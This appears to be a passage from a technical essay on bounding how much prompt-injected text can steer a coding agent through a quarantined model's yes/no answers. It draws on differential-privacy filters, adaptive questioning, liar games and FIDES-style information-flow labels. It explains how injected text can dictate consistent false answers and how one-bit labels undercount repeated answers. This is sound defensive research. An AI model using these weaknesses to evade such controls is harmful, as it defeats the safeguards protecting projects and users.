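Adding up many small privacy losses overstates the likely total. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 for each of 50 yes/no answers. Basic composition gives a total of 5, which allows the attacker to multiply the probability of an action by up to e^5, or about 148. But each answer agrees with the attacker's text only 52.5% of the time. An answer that agrees adds 0.1 to the total loss and one that disagrees subtracts 0.1, so the total after 50 answers averages only 0.25. It reaches 5 only if all 50 agree, which has a chance of about one in 100 trillion.

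Advanced composition takes advantage of this. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it for *k* rounds that each cost (*ε*, *δ*). For any extra failure probability *δ′* that one is willing to accept, the total *δ* is *kδ* + *δ′* and the total *ε* is

*ε*(e^*ε* − 1)*k* + *ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ′*)).

With *ε* = 0.1, *k* = 50, *δ* = 0 and *δ′* = 10^−6, the first term is 0.53 and the second is 3.72. The total is about 4.24 instead of 5, and the factor drops from 148 to about 70. In return, the attacker's chance of success may exceed what that factor allows by up to one in a million.

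At these settings, the formula gives a lower total than simple addition only for 35 or more questions. For ten questions it gives 1.77, while addition gives 1. For a thousand it gives about 27 instead of 100. An agent that asks four or five questions about an issue would gain nothing from it. As with basic composition, the questions may depend on earlier answers, but the number of rounds and the privacy loss allowed in each round must be fixed in advance.

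### When the cost also depends on earlier answers

An agent with open follow-ups might also choose how much privacy loss to allow for each question. It could begin with noisy answers, which reveal little, and allow a greater loss for a more accurate answer once it has something specific to test. Rogers and colleagues point out that the older theorems do not cover this. In one of their examples, an analyst keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. The loop could run for any length of time, so its total privacy loss can't be stated in advance as a fixed *ε*. A coding agent that asks again whenever the answer is "unclear" has the same problem.

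Rogers and colleagues propose two tools. A *privacy filter* takes a budget set in advance and halts the exchange before the total loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and reports a running upper bound on the loss so far. Adding up the loss bounds for the queries actually asked gives a valid filter and a valid odometer. Putting those bounds into the advanced composition formula does not, because the formula assumes that nobody chose them in response to earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues make the formula work for a filter by using larger constants. Their odometer's bound is looser by a factor of up to √(log log *n*) for a database of *n* records, and they prove that such a gap is unavoidable in some cases.

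Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, remove the larger constants from the filter. When every round's own *δ* is zero, their rule lets the exchange continue as long as the next question would keep

√(2 ln(1/*δ*) × Σ*ε_i²*) + ½ Σ*ε_i²*

within the budget. Fifty questions at 0.1 come to about 3.97. That is less than 4.24 only because the older formula has a looser first term, and the best version of advanced composition with fixed costs also gives 3.97. What counts is the sum of the squares, here 0.5. The agent could spend the same budget on one question at 0.5 and 25 at 0.1, and decide which while the exchange is under way. By this measure, choosing costs along the way is free.

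The result changes when the accounting is exact. A single *ε* is a summary, while a full description of a noisy answer gives the smallest possible *δ* for every *ε*. If each round's full description is fixed, engineers can combine the descriptions without loss, even when the questions depend on earlier answers. But a filter can fail if it combines the descriptions of the questions actually asked and stops when the result exceeds the budget. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, and Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, proved this independently.

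For example, suppose the controller answers two questions and offers two kinds of noisy answer. It reverses a "flipped" answer 25% of the time. It passes on a "blanked" answer unchanged 37.5% of the time and otherwise returns a blank. One text demands "yes" to every question, and another demands "no". The budget allows an action's probability under one text to exceed three times its probability under the other by at most 0.375.

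With two flipped answers, the agent's most revealing policy is to act only after two yeses. It acts with probability 0.5625 under the first text and 0.0625 under the second, and 0.5625 − 3 × 0.0625 = 0.375, which meets the budget exactly. With a flipped answer followed by a blanked one, the agent can act whenever the second answer is "yes". It then acts with probability 0.375 under the first text and zero under the second, which also meets the budget exactly.

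Now suppose the agent chooses the second kind of answer after seeing the first. It asks for a flipped answer if the first answer is "yes" and a blanked one if it is "no", then acts if the second answer is "yes". The probabilities become about 0.656 and 0.0625, and the excess is 0.469. Each branch fits the budget on its own, but choosing between them based on the first answer exceeds it. This is because flipped answers are more useful after a "yes" and blanked ones after a "no", so the agent gets the more useful kind each time.

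The problem arises only if the agent can choose the kind of noise for its second question as well as the wording. Regehr and colleagues show that the natural filter is safe for every budget only if the allowed kinds of answer, and all their combinations, can be ranked from least to most revealing. Answers with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise can be ranked this way, but most realistic collections of answers cannot. For a budget stated as (*ε*, *δ*) and noise that treats both texts alike, they prove that the actual privacy loss is at most the intended loss multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They do not know whether the factor has to be that large.

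They also give an equation for the exact worst case. It combines the privacy loss from each possible first question with the worst loss from everything that could follow, then takes the largest result. A maintainer with a committed question tree could work backwards through it before the agent asks anything. With open follow-ups there is no written tree, so the controller needs a rule that is safe for any continuation.

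Such a rule can allow many more answers if it tracks the exchange as it happens. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares filters that use only the plan, filters that also track which noisy procedures the exchange has used, and filters that use the answers too. In one of its constructions, each output determines the next procedure. A filter that tracks the procedures can stop just before the first dangerous one, while a filter that uses only the plan has to stop early in every case. The difference in how many answers the two can allow has no upper limit. For a fixed questionnaire, tracking the procedures adds nothing, because the plan already lists them.

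A filter that also uses the answers can allow more still, but it is easy to build one that fails. In their paper on realisation-level filtering, Taylor and colleagues consider answers that reveal the whole record with a small probability and are otherwise blank. A filter that continues as long as nothing has leaked and the next answer is unlikely to leak anything will never stop before the record leaks, even though each step looks safe. If each answer has a 1% chance of revealing the record, the chance of a leak passes 99% at the 459th question. Their own filter avoids this because its decision to accept the next request doesn't depend on the latest answer.

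A coding agent may also run several exchanges at once, for example one about an issue and one about a log file attached to it, and use an answer from one to choose a question in another. Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023), in *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, prove that any filter or odometer that is valid for single answers is also valid for whole exchanges interleaved in this way.

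The attacker might even change the text partway through, perhaps by adding a comment after the agent replies in public. A theorem by Henzinger and colleagues, which *Online Differentially Private Consistent Clustering* (2026) restates, covers procedures that take in new data as they run. It shows that privacy losses still add up even if an opponent chooses each input after seeing all earlier outputs.

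### Answers about a text the attacker wrote

All these theorems assume a finite privacy loss for each answer, and a coding agent's ordinary exchange with the quarantined model doesn't meet that assumption. One text makes the model always answer "yes" and another makes it always answer "no", so the probability of "yes" changes from one to zero, and no finite *ε* covers that ratio. The definition then holds only with *δ* = 1, which every algorithm satisfies. Short answers don't help, because differential privacy forbids revealing even one bit of a single record with certainty. Running the quarantined model with some randomness doesn't help either if the attacker's text can override it.

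The multiplication argument still works if we compare the attacker's text with a fair coin that picks every yes/no answer, instead of with a second text. Any given answer is at most twice as likely when the attacker dictates it as when the coin picks it, so any transcript of ten answers is at most 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely. Counting transcripts gave the same bound earlier, and here too it doesn't depend on how the questions are chosen.

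To get a finite *ε*, the controller could reverse each yes/no answer with a probability of, say, 25%, using random numbers the attacker cannot see. The attacker's preferred answer then gets through 75% of the time, 1.5 times as often as with a fair coin. Over ten questions the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, compared with 1,024 without the reversals. If random answers lead to harm once in a million exchanges, the worst text can raise that to at most 58 in a million.

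The limit is much weaker when the comparison is with another text instead of a coin. An answer is three times as likely under a text written to produce it as under one written to produce its opposite, so *ε* is ln 3, about 1.1 per answer, and the factor over ten questions is 3^10 = 59,049. The limit is weaker because the other text may make the opposite answer more likely on every question, whereas a coin favors neither answer.

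The flips also affect honest reporters, whose ten answers all arrive correct only 5.6% of the time (0.75^10). If the controller flips answers at any rate *f* below one half, the attacker's factor over a coin is (2(1 − *f*))^10, which is 1,024 times the chance that all ten answers are right. Making honest answers more accurate therefore increases the attacker's factor in the same proportion. For example, asking each question five times, with fresh flips, and passing on the majority answer raises the chance that all ten are right to 34% and the attacker's factor to 343.

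An attacker who needs one exact transcript also gets it only 5.6% of the time, but can file more issues, and twelve attempts give about an even chance of success. A flip rate of 25% is also low by the standards of differential privacy. At *ε* = 0.1, the value in the worked case above, an agent that asked 50 questions about an issue would get about 26 right answers, compared with 25 from coin flips.

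### Pooling many writers

Differential privacy is far more useful when each answer draws on many people, because the noise can then be small compared with the total. Rogers and colleagues describe the standard method. The analyst asks how many records have some property, which one person can change by at most one, and the procedure adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1/*ε*. (Laplace noise is symmetric around zero, and large values are exponentially rare.)

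Suppose a project has 2,000 error reports from independent users, and the agent asks how many of them mention the latest release. With *ε* = 0.1, the noise changes the count by at most 30 reports, or 1.5% of the total, 95% of the time. The agent learns almost everything it needs, while the author of any one report barely affects the answer. But the guarantee weakens with more questions, and after 50 the factor is again 50 to 150, as in the worked case. Lowering *ε* to 0.01 reduces the factor over 50 questions to about 1.65 but widens the noise to about 300 reports, which is too much for a project with 2,000 reports but acceptable for one with 100,000.

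The quarantined model must read each report in a separate context, and ordinary software must do the counting. If one model read all 2,000 reports together, a single malicious report could determine the total. The people writing the reports must also be independent. Dwork and colleagues use the fact that changing *n* records multiplies *ε* by *n*, so an attacker with ten accounts raises *ε* from 0.1 per question to 1. Anyone can open more accounts on GitHub, so a count of reports is only as trustworthy as the project's ability to tell ten people from one person with ten accounts.

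*DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for keeping such accounts. The library attaches to each value a record of how strongly it depends on each data source, so adding a value to itself doubles the recorded dependence. It uses odometers to track the total privacy loss for each source and filters to enforce a limit. Two noisy counts of the same source, each at *ε* = 1, are recorded as a total loss of 2. The library is designed for a programmer who may make mistakes but is not trying to defeat it, which is a fair description of a privileged agent that has not read the attacker's text. A controller built this way could keep a separate total for every author.

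Pooling suits questions such as which fault to repair first. It doesn't help an agent decide whether to merge one person's pull request, because there are no other texts to pool with it. Pooling review scores in a shopping agent, which is covered later with the experiments, is a more natural use.

### Questions that nobody tested on the right cases

Follow-up questions raise a different problem, even when every writer is honest. An error rate that holds for a test chosen beforehand may not hold for a test chosen using the data it is run on. Dwork and colleagues study this problem in statistics and cite a simulation by Freedman that shows it. Freedman selected the variables that looked significant, ran a regression on them using the same data, and found apparently strong relationships where none existed.

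Suppose that, for any question written in advance, the quarantined model gives a badly wrong answer on at most 0.1% of issues. With ten fixed questions, adding the error rates shows that at most 1% of issues get a badly wrong answer to at least one question. If the agent instead asks ten yes/no questions and chooses each one based on the earlier answers, there are 1,023 questions it might ask. Adding their error rates gives a bound of 102.3%, which is no guarantee because it exceeds 100%.

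Even if every question scored 99.9% in testing, an agent that asks only ten questions can be wrong more than 1% of the time, because the model may answer a question wrongly on the very issues that lead to it. In the tenth round there are 512 possible questions. If issues spread evenly over the tree, about 0.2% of them reach each question. The model could answer each question wrongly on 0.1% of all issues, and all of those could be among the 0.2% that reach it. About half of all exchanges would then end with a wrong answer.

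This is why Dwork and colleagues' bound adds up the risk over every possible history, not just the one that occurs. A question about a package's latest release may work well on a random sample of issues, but most of those have nothing to do with packages, and the agent asks the question only about the few that do. A maintainer with a committed question tree can test each question on issues that reach it. With open follow-ups, the maintainer does not know which questions to test.

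Noise can restore some of the lost guarantee. Dwork and colleagues define max-information, which measures how much the output reveals about the data and applies to both noisy answers and short ones. Ten plain yes/no answers have no finite *ε*, but their max-information is at most about 20 bits with a failure probability of 0.1%. Max-information adds up across rounds even when each round depends on the last, so a designer could use it for an exchange that mixes noisy counts over many reports with plain answers about one. Like the earlier bound, this guarantee does not cover an attacker who writes all of the data.

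There is evidence that, for pooled data, allowing follow-ups unavoidably reduces how many questions can be answered accurately. When questions about averages are fixed in advance, that number grows exponentially with the number of records. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs by Hardt and Ullman and by Steinke and Ullman that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can accurately answer more than roughly n² questions from n records when an opponent chooses each question based on earlier answers. That opponent asks the questions, whereas someone attacking a coding agent can only influence them through the answers, so the result is a worst case and doesn't show how much harm follow-ups usually do.

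### Counting only the surprises

Dwork and colleagues avoid much of this penalty by revealing little when an answer is what the analyst expected. In their Thresholdout method, the analyst works freely on one part of the data and uses the reserved part only to check the results. If a check comes out roughly as expected, the method returns the value the analyst already had. Otherwise, it returns a new value with noise added and uses up one unit of a budget *B*. The total privacy loss doesn't depend on the number of questions. It is 2*B*/(*σn*), where *σ* sets the amount of noise and *n* is the number of reserved records.

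Because *n* is in the denominator, the noisy version is of little use for a single issue. The version without noise, SparseValidate, is the model for the earlier rule that passes an issue to a person after a set number of unexpected answers. With 50 yes/no questions and a handover at the fourth surprise, the number of transcripts after which the agent acts on its own is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,876,

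for zero, one, two and three surprises. That is about 14.3 bits of influence, compared with 50 bits and more than a quadrillion transcripts if the answers were unrestricted. If the agent does harm after an average of one in a million of these transcripts, the worst of them has at most a 2.1% chance of harm.

The number of possible questions falls too, but not far enough to restore the error guarantee. An agent that may continue after three surprises can still reach 251,175 different questions, and at an error rate of 0.1% each, the total is far above 100%. If the first surprise ends the exchange, only one path remains, so the agent can ask just 50 different questions, however it chooses them. At most 5% of issues then lead to a wrong answer, the same limit as for a fixed questionnaire of 50.

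Much depends on where the expected answers come from. In Dwork and colleagues' methods, they come from data the analyst already holds. A coding agent has something comparable in the project's own code and tests. It could run the tests, predict which function the issue will identify as faulty, and use the quarantined model only to confirm the prediction. An attacker who wants the agent to look elsewhere must then use up one of the limited number of answers that may contradict a prediction. That limit also stops honest reports of faults the tests don't catch, since those reports are the most likely to contradict the agent's predictions.

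## What query complexity says about fixed and adaptive questions

For the same number of questions, fixed questions and follow-ups allow the same number of transcripts and the same total privacy loss, but the agent may learn more from follow-ups. An agent that asks follow-ups can skip questions that earlier answers have made pointless, so an agent with a fixed list may need many more questions to choose the right repair. Query complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how large this difference can be.

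Most results in query complexity assume that the answers are true. For a coding agent, they apply when the issue's reporter is honest, and they show how many answers the agent needs before it can act well. An attacker could falsify each of those answers.

### Turning a tree into a list

A decision tree is a procedure for finding one fact about a hidden input through questions. Each answer leads either to another question or to a result, and the depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path. A committed question tree is a decision tree in which the hidden input is the content of the issue and the result is the agent's action.

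A fixed questionnaire can always replace a tree. The designer lists every question in the tree, the agent asks them all, and the controller follows the answers from the top of the tree to a result. For a yes/no tree of depth *q*, the list has at most 2^*q* − 1 questions, by the same sum that gave 1,023 for ten rounds. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2018) gives this as the general limit for yes/no answers.

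The list is often much shorter. The tree for the spreadsheet library contains only three different questions, about the kind of issue, the part of the program and the page of the documentation, and the agent asks at most two of them. A questionnaire with all three can replace the tree, but it has 27 possible transcripts instead of seven.

Sometimes, though, the fixed list needs every question in the tree. Suppose a project has 1,024 releases, an issue identifies the one that introduced a fault, and the agent may only ask questions such as "Was it before release 513?" With follow-ups, the agent can halve the range each time and find the release in ten questions. A fixed list that leaves out "Was it before release 601?" can't distinguish release 600 from release 601, and the same is true of every other neighbouring pair. The list therefore needs all 1,023 questions, which is exactly 2^10 −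 1.

Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, call these cut questions. They also study bit questions, which ask whether a given binary digit of the number is 1. Ten bit questions identify the release, and the agent can fix all ten in advance, so there is no gap between fixed and adaptive questions when bit questions are allowed.

### Eleven questions or 1,034

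The addressing function has a gap almost as large. *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees* (Mande, Sanyal and Sherif, 2022) defines it for any power of two. With 1,024 data bits, the function has ten address bits, which give the position of the data bit it returns. With follow-ups, the agent reads the ten address bits and then that data bit, which takes 11 questions.

A fixed questionnaire has to read all 1,034 bits. If it leaves out data bit 700, it fails whenever the address is 700 and that bit decides the result. If it leaves out an address bit, it can't determine which of two data bits to use. Mande and colleagues state the general rule that a fixed questionnaire has to read every bit if the function is defined for every possible input and depends on all its bits.

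A coding agent could face the same problem with a long crash report. Suppose the report names which of a project's 1,024 plug-ins caused the crash and lists whether the user had modified each one. To learn whether the user had modified the faulty plug-in, the agent can identify it with ten yes/no questions and then ask one more about that plug-in. A fixed questionnaire that asks for one listed fact at a time needs the same ten questions plus one for every plug-in.

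Eleven yes/no answers have 2,048 possible transcripts, while 1,034 answers have 2^1,034, a number with 312 digits. The fixed questionnaire may therefore need a far wider channel to be as useful as the follow-up questions.

Whether the wider channel helps an attacker depends on which answers the privileged agent reads. The controller could use the tree to pick out the 11 answers on the path from all 1,034 and pass on only those, so the attacker could still choose among only 2,048 transcripts. If the privileged agent reads the whole list, any answer might affect what it does. In that case, the earlier bound on the worst transcript, which multiplies the average risk by the number of transcripts, guarantees nothing. A designer could also keep the questionnaire short, but the agent would then have to guess more often or pass more issues to a person.

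*Sublinear-Time Lower Bounds for Approximating Matching Size using Non-Adaptive Queries* (2026) points out that fixed questions can run independently of each other, which suits parallel computing. A project could have 1,034 copies of the quarantined model answer at the same time. But each copy would have to read the crash report, so the total computation would be about 94 times that of 11 questions.

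### Letting the quarantined model do the looking up

The addressing function has a large gap between fixed and adaptive questions because each question reads only one bit. But a quarantined model can answer the single fixed question "Had the user modified the plug-in that caused the crash?", which has two possible transcripts, compared with the tree's 2,048. If the agent also has to repair the plug-in, it needs another ten bits to identify it, whether its questions are fixed or adaptive.

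Not every compound question helps. Mande and colleagues consider questions about whether all the bits in a chosen set are 1. Even with these, the addressing function needs a number of fixed questions that grows in proportion to the number of data bits. The question about the crash works because the phrase "the plug-in that caused the crash" makes the quarantined model identify the plug-in.

One fixed question with *N* options can even replace a whole committed tree with *N* endings. The spreadsheet library's tree has seven endings, for example, so the agent could describe all seven and ask which one fits the issue. An attacker who controls the answers can choose among the same *N* endings in both cases. But an honest quarantined model may make more mistakes on such a long question, and the agent gets no intermediate answers to check.

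Open follow-ups are harder to replace because the agent learns from the repository between questions. In the earlier example, the agent opened the file reader's source code, found two functions and asked which one had failed. To ask all its questions up front, it would first have to examine every part of the program that the issue might be about and every package those parts rely on. Follow-ups spare the agent this work even when the quarantined model could answer everything at once.

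The agent could instead give the quarantined model the source code along with the issue and ask which line to change. The attacker's text would then be in the same context as private code, which would allow mauling, as in the sealed-bid auction.

### How large the gaps are in property testing

Much of what researchers know about these gaps comes from property testing. A property tester looks at a few places in a large object, such as a graph, and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. It must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

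For some tasks, follow-ups don't help. Goldreich and Wigderson (2021) mention two in *Non-adaptive vs Adaptive Queries in the Dense Graph Testing Model*: testing whether data satisfies a set of linear equations, and testing whether a sequence of positive integers is in order. For other tasks, the gap is moderate. A *k*-junta is a function that depends on at most *k* of its inputs. Canonne and Gur report that testing whether a function is a *k*-junta takes about *k* questions with follow-ups and about *k*^1.5 without, ignoring logarithmic factors. For *k* = 100, that is roughly 100 questions with follow-ups and 1,000 without.

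In a dense graph, where each question asks whether an edge joins two given vertices, the gap between fixed and adaptive questions is at most quadratic. *A Nearly-Quadratic Gap Between Adaptive and Non-Adaptive Property Testers* (Hurwitz, 2011) explains why. An adaptive tester that asks *q* questions looks at no more than 2*q* vertices. The names of the vertices carry no information, so a random set of 2*q* vertices works just as well. A fixed tester can ask about every pair in that set, which takes fewer than 2*q*² questions, and use the answers to simulate the follow-ups. Replacing ten adaptive questions this way takes 190 fixed questions, compared with 1,023 under the general method.

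Goldreich and Wigderson prove that the gap can come close to this limit. They start with two *n*-by-*n* tables whose rows and columns have been shuffled, and four lists that show how to undo the shuffling. The tester checks whether the unshuffled tables match. With follow-ups, it looks up about √*n* entries in each list, finds a row and a column that appear by chance in the samples for both tables, and compares the two corresponding cells. A fixed tester must pick its cells before seeing the lists, so it needs about *n* of them to have a good chance of including a matching pair. For tables with 10,000 rows, a tester with follow-ups needs a few hundred questions, while a fixed tester needs about 10,000.

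For some problems, researchers don't yet know how much follow-up questions help. *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (He, 2026) studies how to split a graph's *n* vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Estimating this maximum number of edges to within *εn*² takes on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ fixed questions, and at least on the order of 1/*ε*³ questions when follow-ups are allowed. For *ε* = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, follow-ups might reduce 10,000 questions to 1,000, or they might not help at all.

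The gap is much larger in graphs where each vertex has only a few neighbours and a question asks for a neighbour of a given vertex. Canonne and Gur cite a result by Raskhodnikova and Smith on testing properties such as whether the graph is connected or contains no triangles. The number of questions needed doesn't depend on the size of the graph if the tester can ask follow-ups, but with a fixed list it is at least on the order of √*n* for a graph with *n* vertices, or about 1,000 for a million vertices. To look for a triangle, the tester moves from a vertex to its neighbour and then to that neighbour's neighbours. With a fixed list, the tester would have to name those vertices before finding them.

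An issue about a bug is more like this kind of graph, since one answer often names the function or package that the next question is about. The quadratic limit is unlikely to apply. *Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) proves such a limit for samples of very long bit strings if reordering the positions never changes the right verdict. Without that condition, the gap between fixed and adaptive questions can be exponential. A repository does not meet the condition because its files are not interchangeable, and an agent that confuses two of them will repair the wrong one.

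An agent can also combine the two methods by asking its questions in batches and choosing each batch after seeing the answers to the one before. In the plug-in example, a batch of ten followed by a batch of one gets the full benefit of follow-ups. But using one batch too few can greatly increase the number of questions needed. Canonne and Gur construct tasks in which a tester starts at one entry in a list of *n* pointers and follows them from entry to entry. The tester needs roughly *k* questions with *k* rounds of follow-ups, but on the order of *n* with one round fewer. They describe these tasks as "arguably contrived", but prove a weaker result of the same kind for finding cycles of a given odd length in a graph.

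### Attackers who ask the questions

Security researchers have also compared fixed and adaptive questions, but with an attacker asking them. In a side-channel attack, the attacker measures how long a device takes, or how much power it uses, to compute with a secret key. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks* (2007), Köpf and Basin represent such an attack as a tree. Each input the attacker can send divides the possible keys into groups, and the measurement reveals which group contains the real key.

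Their example has four keys and three possible inputs. The first input separates key 1 from the rest, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. An attacker who starts with the second input and then chooses the right follow-up finds any key in two steps. A fixed attack needs all three inputs, again the maximum of 2² − 1, because only the first separates keys 1 and 2, only the second separates keys 2 and 3, and only the third separates keys 3 and 4.

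*Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) gives an example with a larger gap. One of *N* envelopes contains a secret, and each of the others contains a note identifying that envelope. An attacker who can read a note before choosing again needs to open at most two envelopes, while one who must choose them all in advance may need to open *N* − 1.

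They also prove that a fixed list of *h* × *l* questions reveals at least as much as any adaptive strategy that asks at most *l* questions on any path and uses *h* different questions in all. The number *h* can't exceed the number of different questions available. The list repeats each question *l* times because an adaptive attacker might repeat a question to average out noise. If the device always gives the same answer to the same question, *h* questions are enough.

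In these studies, an attacker questions a device that answers honestly. A coding agent asks questions as the defender, and an attacker may be answering. The results therefore show how much the agent can learn from an honestly written issue, but they set no bound on what an attacker can do with false answers. Boreale and Pampaloni explicitly exclude data tampering from their study.

Applied to the agent, the limit favors a published list of questions. If the agent picks ten yes/no questions from a list of 32, a questionnaire with all 32 can replace any decision tree the agent might follow. Without a list, the questionnaire could need up to 1,023 questions. The 32-question version still has about 4.3 billion possible transcripts, compared with 1,024 for the ten follow-ups. The limit is of little use for open follow-ups, because they don't come from a list.

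Boreale and Pampaloni also show that with unlimited questions, follow-ups reveal no more than fixed questions. If two secrets produce the same pattern of answers to each question, no order of asking can tell them apart. For a coding agent, follow-ups can reduce the number of questions needed, but they can't recover a fact that doesn't affect the answer to any permitted question.

### One false answer at the start

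An attacker may control only some of the answers. Suppose a user reports that anyone can read other customers' invoices by changing a number in a web address, and a stranger adds a comment containing an injection. The agent first asks a quarantined model what kind of issue this is, and the model reads the whole thread to answer. For later questions, the quarantined model reads only the original post, so the attacker controls only the first answer.

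Suppose an agent follows a committed question tree. If the first answer is "bug report", it next asks "Can people see data that isn't theirs?" If the first answer is "documentation problem", it asks "Which page is wrong?" An attacker who makes the first answer "documentation problem" keeps the agent from asking about the data, although the quarantined model would have answered that question truthfully. With a fixed questionnaire, the agent asks both questions and gets "documentation problem" together with "yes, people can see data that isn't theirs". A controller could pass that contradiction to a maintainer.

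A lie can do more damage with a decision tree than with a fixed questionnaire, even when both allow the same number of possible transcripts. If the attacker can falsify at most one of ten yes/no answers, either method has 11 possible transcripts: the honest one and one for each possible lie. With the questionnaire, the agent still gets true answers to the other nine questions it planned to ask. With the tree, the answers after the lie may all be true, but the lie may have led the agent to ask questions unrelated to the issue.

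The designer of a tree can reduce this risk by asking about exposed data on every branch, or by adding "none of these" to the list of pages. An honest quarantined model would choose "none of these" for the invoice report, and the agent could then ask again what kind of issue it is. An agent with open follow-ups can ask again without a designer's help if it notices an odd answer, so follow-ups can expose a lie as well as hide one.

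### Playing against a liar

Mathematicians have studied when a questioner can find the answer despite lies in the Rényi–Ulam game, a version of Twenty Questions. Carole thinks of one of *N* numbers, and Paul tries to identify it with *Q* yes/no questions. If Carole always tells the truth, Paul can win exactly when *N* is at most 2^*Q*. In the harder version, she may lie in up to a fixed fraction *r* of her answers, and both players know *r*.

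Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, determine how large *r* can be before Paul can no longer be sure of winning. The limit depends on the rules:

- 1/4 if Carole sees all the questions before answering any
- 1/3 if Paul can choose each question after hearing the earlier answers
- 1/2 if, in addition, Carole's share of lies may not exceed *r* at any point in the game

Below each limit, the number of questions Paul needs grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

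With a fixed list, the limit is 1/4 because Carole can make two numbers fit equally well by lying in about a quarter of her answers. Each number has its own pattern of true answers. A yes/no question separates at most about half of all pairs of numbers, even when it splits the numbers into two equal groups, so some two numbers have patterns that differ in at most about half the answers. If Carole lies in half of the places where they differ, both numbers fit equally well.

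Follow-up questions let Paul concentrate on answers that conflict. Dhagat and colleagues describe a strategy in which he keeps a current range and asks whether the number is in its left half. If Carole says no, he asks about the right half. If she says no again, her two answers contradict the earlier one that put the number in this range, so Paul discards all three and goes back a step. At least one of the three was a lie, so if fewer than a third of all her answers are lies, she can't force him back often enough to use up his questions.

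For 1,024 numbers and 30% lies, this strategy needs at most 210 questions, and up to 63 of the answers may be false. No fixed list of questions, however long, can guarantee success at that rate. Knowing Paul's strategy doesn't help Carole, because it works whatever she answers. The strategy would therefore work in a committed question tree even if the attacker had read the tree.

Follow-ups also help when lies are rare. Suppose an agent needs ten independent yes/no facts, can ask about only one fact at a time, and knows that at most three answers will be false. According to Dhagat and colleagues' formulas, a fixed list must ask about each fact seven times, or 70 questions in total. With follow-ups, 43 are enough. The agent asks about each fact four times, then repeats a question only where the answers disagree, until one answer has come up four times.

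The limit of 1/2 applies when Carole's share of lies is checked after every answer. Her first answer then has to be true, because a single lie would make her share 100%. This rule would prevent the attack on the invoice report, which depends on a lie at the start.

A coding agent can use these strategies only if something limits the share of false answers. The low average success rate in the tests of Jev doesn't set this limit, because a single text that takes over the quarantined model can make every answer in an exchange false. Repeating a question doesn't help if the model is deterministic and has no memory, because it will give the same false answer each time.

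Separate sources could provide such a limit. Suppose 30 users report the same fault, a separate quarantined model reads each report, and the agent divides its questions evenly among the models. If the honest users agree about the facts and the models reading their reports answer correctly, the agent can tolerate up to nine malicious reports with follow-up questions and up to seven with a fixed questionnaire. These limits hold only if the attacker can't open enough accounts to exceed them.

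### When every answer is false

None of these strategies helps if the attacker controls every answer. Dhagat and colleagues note that an adversary who may lie without limit can always defeat the search. Carole can pick a wrong number and answer every question truthfully about it. Her answers never contradict each other, and Paul sees exactly what he would have seen if that number were the real one.

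An attacker can do the same by instructing the quarantined model to answer as if it were reading a different, ordinary issue. Extra questions can force the false answers to agree with each other, but the attacker can still choose any consistent set of answers. If the agent uses the 210-question strategy to find which of 1,024 releases introduced a fault, the attacker can still make it pick any of the 1,024, just as with ten questions and no checks.

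The agent can test some of these stories against the project's own code, which the attacker can't change. For example, if the fault began in release 600 according to the answers, the agent can run releases 599 and 600 and compare the results. It can't check what the reporter wants in this way.

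## Formal models of agents: do they count repeated answers?

A controller usually can't verify whether an answer is true, but it can always track where the answer came from. Information-flow control does this by giving every value a label, the simplest being T (trusted) and U (untrusted). When a program combines two values, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of T and U is U, so anything computed partly from untrusted text is untrusted. Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy, for example that only trusted values may determine whether the agent edits code.

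Under a strict policy of this kind, a coding agent could never act on what it learned from an issue. Endorsement makes an exception by relabelling an untrusted value as trusted. Researchers have proposed several conditions for endorsing an answer, most of which apply to one answer at a time.

### FIDES and the one-bit label

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft agent design that keeps a label for the whole conversation. When a tool returns text that would make this label stricter, FIDES hides the text in a variable, as Willison's design does.

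To learn something about the text, the agent sends a quarantined model a question and a format for the answer. Constrained decoding prevents the model from producing anything outside that format. The answer goes into another variable. The agent can then inspect that variable, which adds the answer's label to the conversation's label.

FIDES includes the answer's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry:

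bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

"Bool" is a yes/no value, "enum" is a choice from a list, and ⊑ means "ranks no higher than". A yes/no answer about an untrusted but public email gets the label ((U, L), bool), where U means untrusted and L means not secret. A policy may let an answer with this label decide an important action, because the untrusted text has contributed at most one bit. The same policy can forbid using a string from that email to decide the action.

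When FIDES combines two values, it joins the security labels and the types separately. Joining a label with itself changes nothing, so for two yes/no answers the result is

((U, L), bool) ⊔ ((U, L), bool) = ((U, L), bool).

Ten inspected yes/no answers therefore leave the conversation with the same label as one, so a policy that allows one bit of influence also allows ten. An attacker who controls all ten answers can choose among 1,024 combinations. Similarly, a yes/no answer and a choice from three options have six combinations, but together they get only the label of the three-way choice.

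Joining any label *ℓ* with itself gives the same label (*ℓ* ⊔ *ℓ* = *ℓ*), so a repeated answer with the same label doesn't change the label of the result. The joined label shows whether an untrusted source contributed to a value, but little about how much.

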